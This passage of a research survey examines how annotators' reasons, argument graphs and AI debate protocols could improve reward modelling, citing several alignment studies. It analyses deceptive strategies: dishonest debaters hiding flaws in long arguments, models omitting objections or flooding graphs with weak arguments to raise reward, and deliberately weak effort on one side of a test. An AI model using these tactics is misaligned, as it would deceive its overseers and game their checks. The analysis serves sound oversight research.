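They describe each answer by a vector of features $x$ and assume that the voters' preferences and the reward are weighted sums of those features, $r(x) = \langle \theta, x \rangle$. Under this assumption, the Bradley-Terry method fails both axioms, as does a broad family of methods that minimise a convex penalty. The failure of Pareto optimality is surprising because every standard voting method satisfies it.

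Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one voter. Suppose the voter gives an answer's first feature a weight of 0.5 and its second a weight of 1, and the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The weights that best fit the voter's three pairwise choices are then about 1.00 and 0.06:

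| Answer | Features | Voter's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The only voter prefers c to b, but the fitted reward ranks b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs greatly from the other answers in its first feature. Putting nearly all the weight on that feature makes both choices much more probable. This weighting gets the comparison of b and c wrong, but the two answers are so similar that the mistake adds little to the penalty. The total penalty is 1.34, compared with 1.68 for weights in the same proportion as the voter's own.

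Developers don't usually cap the weights like this, but disagreement among several voters can have the same effect, because a large gap in reward between two answers is heavily penalised for every voter who preferred the lower-scoring one. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters, so in their setting an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic can get the higher reward. They prove that the problem can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. For linear rewards, they recover Pareto optimality in an idealised dataset whose comparisons all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, though majority consistency can fail even there.

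These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Ge and colleagues note earlier work in which Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality if the reward can take any value for each answer. A reward model built from a large language model is also much more flexible than a network with one small hidden layer, and large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) provide some evidence from real data in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They fitted a linear reward with an explicit penalty for each axiom violation. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, it violated the axioms about 16% less often than a linear Bradley-Terry reward did. They also found an incorrect value in the original proof by Ge and colleagues, but say the theorem still holds after correcting it.

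The result is a weaker argument for recording reasons than it may seem, because Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that satisfies both axioms using only the voters' rankings. So the fault lies in the usual way of fitting rewards to comparisons, not in the comparisons. An argument graph might not avoid the problem either, since a small reward model trained to imitate a graph's scores could misorder similar answers for much the same reason.

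### When an annotator's reasons should count

Even a perfect record of someone's reasons is useful only if developers have grounds to act on them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In *extension*, annotators stand in for the developers and try to judge as the developers would. In *evidence*, annotators tell the developers something new about the world or about what a community thinks. In *authority*, annotators are a representative sample of the public with the right to decide.

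Companies rarely say which role they intend. Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and because they marked down prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work looks more like evidence, since it mostly left annotators to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

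Coyne mentions free-form writing only as one possible format for feedback, but the three roles imply quite different uses for written reasons:

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What a written reason could add |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model right about a dose of medicine? | Evidence about facts | Others can check it, and one good reason can outweigh many votes |
| Is a phrase offensive? | Evidence about a community | Little, since the number of people who object matters more than how well they argue |
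| Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | An explanation, but the group's decision counts even if its reasons are weak |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | A way to see whether the annotator understood the developers' policy |

An argument graph therefore suits factual questions best. In the warfarin graph, whether A's answer is dangerous is a factual question, and a pharmacist's reason should count for more than ten hunches. For a political question, an argument graph could do harm by taking influence away from people who argue badly. Coyne advises developers to split annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to its proper role. So a developer could use a graph to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and a plain vote or a company policy for the other dimensions.

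### Proposals to decide through arguments

Advocates of argument graphs care most about whether people can challenge a decision. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose having a language model write the arguments and a separate program apply the semantics. Each argument would link to the text it came from. In their medical example, a physician adds a contraindication to a graph that supports prescribing a drug, which may reverse the recommendation.

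Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that such corrections could also serve as feedback for aligning the system with a profession's norms. This is close to using a graph as training data, and it is easier than asking annotators to write reasons from scratch, because the physician only has to add the one missing argument. But they offer a research agenda rather than results, and they list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting a graph takes longer than working without one.

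In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want the system to rank several hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one. They list principles that the ranking should satisfy, and several existing semantics satisfy most of them. Monotonicity means that adding evidence for a hypothesis never lowers its rank. Dominance means that if two hypotheses face the same objections, and one has all the other's support and more, it ranks at least as high. These principles resemble Pareto optimality, and they hold for any graph. However, they only constrain how the ranking is calculated and don't ensure that the evidence is true.

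Argument networks, a more ambitious scheme, are meant for future AI systems that can out-argue people. Such a system would have to justify its conclusion with a network of small steps. A person could assess each step on its own, ideally without knowing what the whole argument was about. Because the network could be huge, other systems would predict how people would assess each step. A scoring rule would then combine the predictions, perhaps giving more weight to people who are hard to fool.

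The scheme's most original part is a test of the scoring rule. Developers would ask AI systems to build the best network for a claim and the best network for its opposite. If both scored well, the rule would have too much "wiggle room", and a high score would reflect skill in arguing more than truth. Some systems could compete to propose scoring rules, and others to expose flawed rules by producing such contradictions.

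This test catches some bad rules but not all. A rule that always favours one side passes because it never gives high scores to both of two contradictory conclusions, so the scheme restricts the information the rules can use. The test also needs systems that put equal effort into both sides. If a system deliberately built a weak network for the true conclusion, the rule would look safe while favouring the false one, and the scheme has no worked-out defence against this. The scheme also depends on accurate predictions of human judgement, and on breaking arguments into pieces that people can understand, which may be possible only in fields like mathematics.

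The contradiction test would work on ordinary argument graphs too. A developer could take many pairs of answers, A and B, and ask a model for the strongest possible graph supporting each. If both claims regularly ended up near 0.9, the final strength would be a poor reward.

### Debate as one path through a tree

The best-known mathematical guarantees about arguments come from debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, where one system's win is the other's loss. In their example, a user asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

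The full justification for the right answer is the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, which is far too big to read. If every argument had three possible replies and the debate ran for ten replies, the tree would contain almost 90,000 arguments, and the judge would see eleven of them. One path can stand in for the whole tree because both debaters pick their best moves. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it.

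Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the length of the question $q$. Alice is right if

$$\exists x_0\; \forall x_1\; \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that she can answer whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge sides with her. Without any debate, the judge can solve problems in P. If one system gives an answer with evidence the judge can check, the judge can solve problems in NP. Each further round goes one level up this hierarchy of classes. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with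 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If Alice claims a different total, she must also say how many primes are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts has to be false. Bob points to the false one, Alice splits that half again, and after at most 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add the counts and check whether that number is prime.

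The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final step. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies. They claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the case for debate with human judges depends on this claim, which only experiments with judges can test.

Dung's framework has the same alternating structure. In a graph without cycles, the grounded extension contains c exactly when an accepted argument attacks each of c's attackers. So perfect debaters restricted to the arguments in the graph would reach Dung's verdict by playing out one path. In the warfarin graph, Bob attacks c with a1, Alice answers with a2, and Bob has no reply.

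In the numerical semantics, by contrast, an argument's final strength depends on all the branches at once. This matters when an answer has many small faults, none decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not in general.

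### Arguments with hidden flaws

Debaters with limited computing power face a problem that the original theorem excludes by assumption. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had people debate physics questions and found that the dishonest side could often build a long argument with an error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that some step is probably wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument.

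Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one claim is false, but if an honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number. A judge might find this particular argument suspicious, but in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

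The dishonest debater builds them by picking a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right but has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for that subclaim, then repeat the process further down the argument. After enough repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

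Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the same amount of power. In complexity theory terms, this reduces the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class in which a judge, using some randomness, can check a complete written proof of manageable length. They also doubt that debate can verify what an expert knows from long experience, because the expert may have no explicit argument that a layperson could follow.

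An argument graph can make hidden flaws worse. A long proof depends on every step, but DF-QuAD treats supporters as separate reasons that each help on their own. If a conclusion requires two independent premises that each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 25%. Drawn as two supporters with a strength of 0.5, the same premises give a combined support of 0.75. A hundred independent steps with a strength of 0.99 each give a combined support of practically 1, although the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. A graph for this kind of reasoning needs a way to mark premises that only work together, which plain support arrows don't provide.

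### Debaters with limited computing power

Later protocols try to give the honest side a strategy that it has enough computing power to carry out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that the debater with the correct answer gets the larger expected reward even if it can use only a fixed amount of computing time. The proof applies to tasks that a computer could carry out step by step, with occasional requests for human judgements, which are treated as correct by definition. The judge uses an efficient algorithm that needs only a few of these judgements. The result therefore covers questions for which the honest debater can lay out and carry out a step-by-step procedure, but not those that depend on an expert's intuition that nobody can break into steps. It also doesn't cover cases where the human judgements are wrong.

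*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses the problem of hidden flaws. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as an imbalance of effort, in which the dishonest debater can do little work and force the honest one to do far more. In the new protocol, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

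The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in a suspicious argument. If the argument has a hundred steps, the estimator can give each one a probability of 99%, which leaves the conclusion at 37%. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular step's probability is wrong.

The guarantee assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An honest proof of a hundred steps that all have to hold is not stable, since a 1% doubt about each step is enough to undermine it. The prover has to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and nobody knows how many important questions have one. Stability would be worth checking in argument graphs anyway. The warfarin verdict under quadratic energy would fail such a check, because it flipped when a2's base score fell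 from 0.8 to 0.7.

### Checks by a person who makes mistakes

All these results rely on a judge who gets the small steps right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a person who sometimes gets them wrong. In their setting, one language model makes a claim and a person checks selected details. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails or time runs out. If each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim, whatever the model says, then the overall chance of ever accepting a false claim can also be bounded.

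Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If it has to meet 20 requirements and the person checks one at random, a bad schedule fails at least 1 time in 20. To get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the person would have to require 59 passed checks in a row, which is more work than checking all 20 requirements. If the person also wrongly fails 1% of the checks on a good schedule, it has only a 55% chance of passing all 59. If each check instead caught a false claim half the time, five would be enough, and with the same 1% error rate a true claim would pass all five 95% of the time.

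So small checks help only when each has a good chance of exposing an error, and they help least when a long argument has a single false step. Zhang and colleagues treat these probabilities as inputs that must be supplied for each application, but nobody knows them for most arguments in ordinary language. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their assessments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a bad sign for argument networks, at least with the judges and methods of 2020.

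The model also covers only statements that are definitely true or false. "Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin" qualifies, but "B is the better reply" probably doesn't, because that also depends on how much directness matters.

### Missing arguments

None of these theorems covers an argument graph that a single annotator or model has filled in. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for a missing argument, because finding it wins the debate. An annotator who has already picked B has little reason to look for the best objection to B, and a model rewarded for a high final strength has a reason to leave the objection out. The semantics can't detect the omission. Without a1, c would have a strength of 0.70 under DF-QuAD instead of 0.64, so the model would earn more reward by leaving out an objection than by answering it.

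Training could bring back the opponent by having one model build the graph and rewarding another for adding an argument that changes the verdict. This would restore the incentive that makes debate work, but also debate's difficulties. The second model might not be able to find a hidden flaw, and two copies of the same model may miss the same things. Some arguments also depend on facts that neither model has, such as a doctor's approval of a short course of ibuprofen, so people would still need a way to add arguments themselves.

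### Flooding a graph with weak arguments

A model could also add too many arguments. Suppose it attacks c in the warfarin graph with trivial objections of strength 0.1 each. Under DF-QuAD, three of them lower c from 0.64 to 0.52, and a fourth lowers it to 0.49, which reverses the verdict. Dung's framework is even more vulnerable to this, since a single trivial objection defeats c if nobody answers it.

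Monotonicity and dominance don't discourage a model from padding its case, because under them padding carries no penalty. Yin and colleagues also want rankings to be robust, so that small changes to the evidence don't cause large reversals, but they say it is unclear whether existing methods achieve this.

Counting only the strongest argument on each side would leave c at 0.64, but ten real and independent faults would count no more than a single fault. Merging arguments that make the same point would be fairer, but it requires software that can tell a repetition from a new point.

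A better remedy comes from the debate rules that Irving and colleagues propose, under which a debater can win by refuting just one of an opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Each weak argument therefore puts the debater who makes it at risk of losing. In a numerical graph, a refuted argument's strength only falls towards 0, and its author is not penalized. A developer could copy the debate rule by subtracting reward for each argument that an opponent refutes, though too large a penalty would discourage honest but uncertain arguments.

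### Base scores still come from somewhere

The graph can only combine the strengths it is given. If a reward model trained on pairwise preferences supplies the base scores, any confusion between safety and hedging in that model will carry over into the scores. If a language model supplies them, they will reflect what it learned in training. Yin and colleagues take the weights of arguments and arrows as given, and the debate theorems take the judge's final verdicts as given, so neither removes the need for human judgement.

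Supporters can answer that the judgements become smaller and easier to check. A pharmacist can look up whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin without having an opinion on which reply is better. Similarly, the judge of a debate about primes has only a single number to test. This answer is convincing for a2, which is a claim about medicine, but much less so for a1, because no reference book gives the right base score for "B evades the question". Someone has to decide how much evasion matters compared with danger, and the simplest way to find out what people think may be to show them two replies and ask which they prefer.

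## Annotation studies: collecting reasons alongside preferences

Developers who ask annotators which of two replies is better can also ask why. Several groups of researchers have done this, or had a language model write the reasons, and then trained models on the results. The annotators wrote paragraphs, ticked boxes or rated criteria. None of these studies collected a full argument graph, because none recorded which reasons attack which others. They test whether reasons are worth adding to preferences, but can't show whether mapping the relations between reasons would justify the extra work.

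### Reasons as text to imitate

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported an early, discouraging result. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers, picked a winner by a slight, clear or large margin, and explained their choice in a free-text box. After dropping the pairs that split the annotators, the researchers used the remaining 7,118 to train several reward models, all from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners.

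| Reward model | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, choices weighted by margin | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Written verdict, choices only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Written verdict after a full justification | 88.1 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

The overall score also includes a category of easier chat questions. The last two models read both answers together and write a verdict, but the final one learned to write an annotator's justification first. Comparing these two is the fairest test of the justifications, which lowered the score by 1.9 points. The gap to the plain Bradley-Terry model is larger, but the format may explain part of it, since Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two answers together is harder than scoring each separately.

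Most of the loss came from maths and code. On hard chat questions, the justifications raised accuracy by 2.2 points, though a difference that small could be noise. Wang and colleagues note that their training data most resembles the hard chat questions, so the reasons may have helped on familiar kinds of question and transferred badly to others. Adding a rating from 1 to 3 for the size of the margin helped the Bradley-Terry model more than adding a paragraph of justification helped the written verdict.

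Wang and colleagues think the model can infer why an answer won better from people's choices than from their explanations. They also warn that their dataset was small and its justifications free-form, and that more structured reasons could change the conclusion. An argument graph would be much more structured, so this result is only weak evidence against it. The training method may also partly explain the result. A model that learns to reproduce a justification word by word is penalised for phrasing the same point differently, so much of the training goes into matching the wording.

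Another study from the same year found that reasons did help, but a machine wrote them. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, asked language models with at most 8 billion parameters to explain why the winning answer in each pair had won. They then added the explanation $r$ to the DPO penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

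Here $m$ is the gap between the policy's implied rewards for the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term is ordinary DPO. The second also trains the policy $\pi$ to explain the choice, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. With explanations, the policy needed as little as a third as much data as with ordinary DPO. With the same amount of data, its win rate against the model it started from was 8–9% higher than with ordinary DPO, and it was less prone to long-winded answers.

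This is good evidence that training on explanations can be useful, but weak evidence for asking people for their reasons. The model that writes the explanation is told which answer won and has no access to the annotator's thoughts. For the warfarin pair, it would probably write about bleeding even if the annotator had picked B for its cautious tone. Just and colleagues find in their mathematical analysis that a rationale adds most when it predicts the preference well and when a prediction from the answers alone would be biased. But an explanation written to fit a known choice will predict that choice whether or not it gives the annotator's real reason.

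### Reasons as a check on a model's own reasons

More recent work compares human reasons with a model's own. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba, studies generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then pick one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding the right pick. This works well in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. But when there are only two options, a model can often pick the right one for a bad reason.

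The Alibaba team used the written comments in HelpSteer3 to measure how often this happens. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a critique that found a real fault the human had missed would also count as a failure.

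To reward good critiques, the team has a separate language model extract the main points from the human's critique and the reward model's, leaving out nitpicks. An overlap score then reflects both how many of the human's points the reward model found and how many of the reward model's points the human shared. The reward model receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick, plus a bonus if the overlap score is above 0.5, and nothing for a wrong pick, however good its critique.

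The team checked this measure on 49 critiques they had labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini judged 49% of them correctly when asked directly, and 86% when it could compare them with the human critique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 73% to 92%. The human reasons seem to contain something these models could not supply themselves, though 49 critiques is a very small sample.

The bonus also improved the reward model's choices. With all other settings unchanged, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, and the average rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which does not match its columns.) The team then used each reward model to train a policy. On a set of difficult prompts, the policy trained with human critiques won 52% of comparisons and the other won 39%, with the rest tied. It also wrote shorter answers, so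 length can't explain the gain. However, all four judges were language models, and their results differed a lot. The critique-trained policy led by 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, but by only 5 with Qwen3-Max.

Human reasons may have helped here, when they had not in 2024, because this method rewards a model for making the same points as the annotator, in any words. Limiting that reward to right choices also seems to matter, since the average fell to 62.8% when the team gave it for wrong choices as well. But the two studies used different data, models and benchmarks, and neither tested the other's method.

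The extraction step breaks each critique into separate points, which resemble the nodes of an argument graph, but it doesn't connect them. An annotator's point that "A's direct answer is dangerous" would count as one match, with no record that it also responds to the complaint about evasion.

### Reasons turned into principles

Developers can also use reasons to write general principles that guide a model on questions no annotator has seen. Inverse Constitutional AI, described above, is the natural baseline because it infers principles from choices without any stated reasons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much the method can recover from labels alone by reversing every label in a set of human preferences, so that the worse answer was always marked as preferred. From 65 of these reversed pairs, GPT-4o wrote a constitution that let it predict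 66% of unseen reversed labels, compared with 27% without one. With the original labels, a constitution gave no real improvement, because GPT-4o already favoured the same kinds of answers as the annotators. Labels alone can therefore provide principles that a model would not otherwise apply, but Findeis and colleagues accept that other principles could fit the same labels.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how a preference label can mislead when the reason for it is missing. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one, explaining that the shorter reply was "a little snarky" and that asking for the question in English seemed dismissive. A model trained only on the label might instead learn that people like detail.

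Grounded Constitutional AI starts from annotators' explanations of their choices. A language model rewrites each explanation as one or more general principles, and software groups the similar ones. The language model then summarises the most central principles in each group. The method scores each summary by how well it predicts the annotators' choices, and the best five go into the constitution.

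The other five principles come from PRISM, a survey in which people described what principles AI should follow in general, before talking to any model. Bell and colleagues split these statements into single principles, grouped them in a way meant to represent different sets of values fairly, and kept the groups with the closest internal agreement. For comparison, they also used Inverse Constitutional AI to derive ten principles from the same HelpSteer2 preference labels, without the justifications or the survey.

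Fifty-one people compared the two constitutions. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the other. The result was nearly the same for governing AI across the United States, at 40 to 10 with one tie. On moral grounding, 43 people rated the grounded constitution higher and 2 rated the other higher. The margin was smaller on whether a diverse community could accept the constitution, at 25 to 10 with 16 ties.

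When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, the advantage disappeared. On a five-point scale, personal agreement averaged 4.44 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for the labels-only ones, not a significant difference. The only significant difference was on fairness, where the labels-only principles scored higher (4.33 to 4.08). Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. That seems right, and the lists suggest why. The labels-only constitution consists of advice such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". Few people would object to any one of these principles, but the list includes nothing about telling the truth or avoiding harm.

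The grounded constitution covers both, but it is unclear whether annotators' reasons deserve the credit. Bell and colleagues counted how often various themes appeared in the two sources:

| Theme | Annotators' reasons | PRISM value statements |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

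Across the questions about personal use and governing, 70 written answers mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all of them favoured the grounded constitution. Those themes are rare in the annotators' reasons but fairly common in the separate value statements. The value statements could therefore explain most of the 41 votes, and the reasons could have added little. A third constitution, built from the annotators' reasons alone, would have separated the two effects, but participants saw only two. Bell and colleagues list using two datasets as a limitation and say that, in practice, the reasons and values should come from the same people.

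The comparison of trained models has the same confound. Bell and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B on each constitution. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (62.4% for the grounded model and 62.1% for the other), and on BBQ, a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). The MMLU result is unsurprising, since a constitution about manners and honesty shouldn't change what a model knows. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the other's, but only the grounded model's constitution told it to avoid harm.

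The table also shows a limit of collecting reasons one comparison at a time. Annotators comment on the answers in front of them, so they don't mention danger when neither answer is dangerous. An argument graph drawn for a single pair of answers would have the same gap, so developers would need another source for concerns that ordinary conversations rarely raise.

*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotator's reasons with a debate. Language models play several personas who argue about each comparison, and the method draws a set of principles, called a constitution, from their competing explanations. On two benchmarks of creative writing and similar tasks, it predicted preferences better on average than other principle-based methods, and better than asking a model to deliberate. Language models also preferred its constitutions, but the study doesn't report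 whether people did.

Of these methods, the persona debate most resembles an argument graph, because it collects reasons on both sides of each comparison. But the personas' reasons are only guesses at why people chose as they did, even if they predict the choices well.

### Reasons as tick boxes

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) is a small robotics study that collected 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated vehicle driving around obstacles. For each comparison, a person picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. The researchers then trained driving policies on a mixture of the learned reward and an ordinary reward for reaching the goal. Three people compared how the policies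 drove without knowing which was which.

| Reward model trained on | Raters' score, weight 0.1 | Raters' score, weight 0.2 | Success rate, weight 0.1 | Success rate, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33% | 23% | 67% | 65% |
| Preferences and reasons | 65% | 67% | 73% | 68% |
| Preferences with regularisation | 68% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 80% | 78% | 73% |

Adding reasons to plain preferences led raters to prefer the resulting policy roughly twice as often when the learned reward had the lower weight in the mixture, and nearly three times as often when it had the higher weight. But regularisation, which penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next, did as well or better and requires nothing from the annotator. Once it was in place, raters preferred the policy slightly less often when reasons were added.

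Regularisation and predicting reasons may have solved the same problem. A preference between clips constrains only each clip's total reward, so the same choices can fit very different moment-by-moment rewards, including erratic ones that are bad to train on. Regularisation rules out the erratic rewards directly. Predicting reasons could have a similar effect by making the network represent smoothness and distance from obstacles. The researchers could have checked whether the content of the reasons mattered by training a model on randomly shuffled tags. If that had helped as much, the reasons would have been working only as a stabiliser.

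The study used three raters and a simulated vehicle, so it provides little evidence about chatbots, but it is a useful warning about baselines. If Nayak and colleagues had compared reasons only with plain preferences, reasons would have looked clearly better. The 2018 robot experiment described earlier also used comparisons alone as a baseline.

### Cost and disagreement

The Alibaba team says that human critiques are expensive and hard to scale, and that most existing datasets contain only labels. Of their 164,000 training pairs, only those from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. The model did worse when they gave the bonus for good critiques on some pairs and rewarded only the correct choice on the others than when they ignored the critiques. They think the two kinds of reward conflicted.

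To address this, they trained another model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed, and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. On data similar to the training set, this worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. It also made each training step 26% slower for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter one. So a developer may not need a human reason for every comparison, but still needs a fairly large set of human reasons to start with.

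Using the reasons can also take a lot of compute. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that scoring an answer with a Bradley-Terry model takes about as much compute as generating one token, or word fragment, while a model that writes its justification may need to generate hundreds. During reinforcement learning, a developer has to spend that compute on every answer the policy produces.

Disagreement between annotators is a harder problem. For HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the direction and size of each preference was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers raised it to 0.88 by keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropping pairs with a wide spread or no clear winner. This filter makes sense for training an ordinary reward model, but if one annotator picked A for its directness and another picked B for its safety, it could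 remove the pair whose reasons would be most informative. Both figures measure agreement on choices only. Two annotators who both pick B may have quite different reasons, so agreement on whole graphs would probably be lower.

In 2025, OpenAI tried to preserve disagreements by asking about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four answers to each of a series of contentious prompts and explain their choices. The participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these ratings into a public dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers had to filter out raw entries that were useless as reasons, such as "+1" or "I like this".

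Many of the remaining criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. In an argument graph, these two criteria would attack each other, and a ranking of values could determine which one prevails. The full version of CoVal instead adds up the ratings of all the criteria an answer meets, much like a rubric. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict.

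Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched about 75% of the pairwise orderings in the crowd's combined ranking. The two versions were almost equally accurate, which suggests dropping the conflicting criteria lost little. But this wasn't a demanding test of conflict, because all the new answers were variants of the answer the crowd had liked best. The study also mainly compared the scores with guessing, so it doesn't show whether the criteria predict preferences better than a reward model trained on the same people's rankings.

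### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) points out that the usual training procedure already assumes that each person has a preference and that the annotation task captures it. Asking for reasons also assumes that people know why they chose as they did, which psychologists have doubted for decades. In a well-known experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and they explained the choice by differences in quality that did not exist.

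In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on AI feedback. Fifty online annotators compared pairs of answers and then justified their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Annotators failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Their justifications for rejected answers were as long as those for their actual choices and took about the same time to write.

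In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The annotator picked an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised it for its "specific and accurate information". Anyone training on that justification would learn that this annotator values accuracy, even though the praised statement is false.

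Wu's experiment doesn't show that most ordinary justifications are invented. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons, so some may have forgotten an unfamiliar text, whereas a normal annotation page can keep both answers in view. Some justifications also fitted the original choice better than the swapped answer, which suggests that those participants remembered something of their real reasons. But the experiment does show that a fluent, specific reason is poor evidence that it caused the choice, and that developers can't identify invented reasons by their length or how long they took to write.

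HelpSteer2-Preference may show a similar effect, since annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people favour the answer they read last. If the second explanation is right, some choices depended on position, and probably no annotator gave that as a reason.

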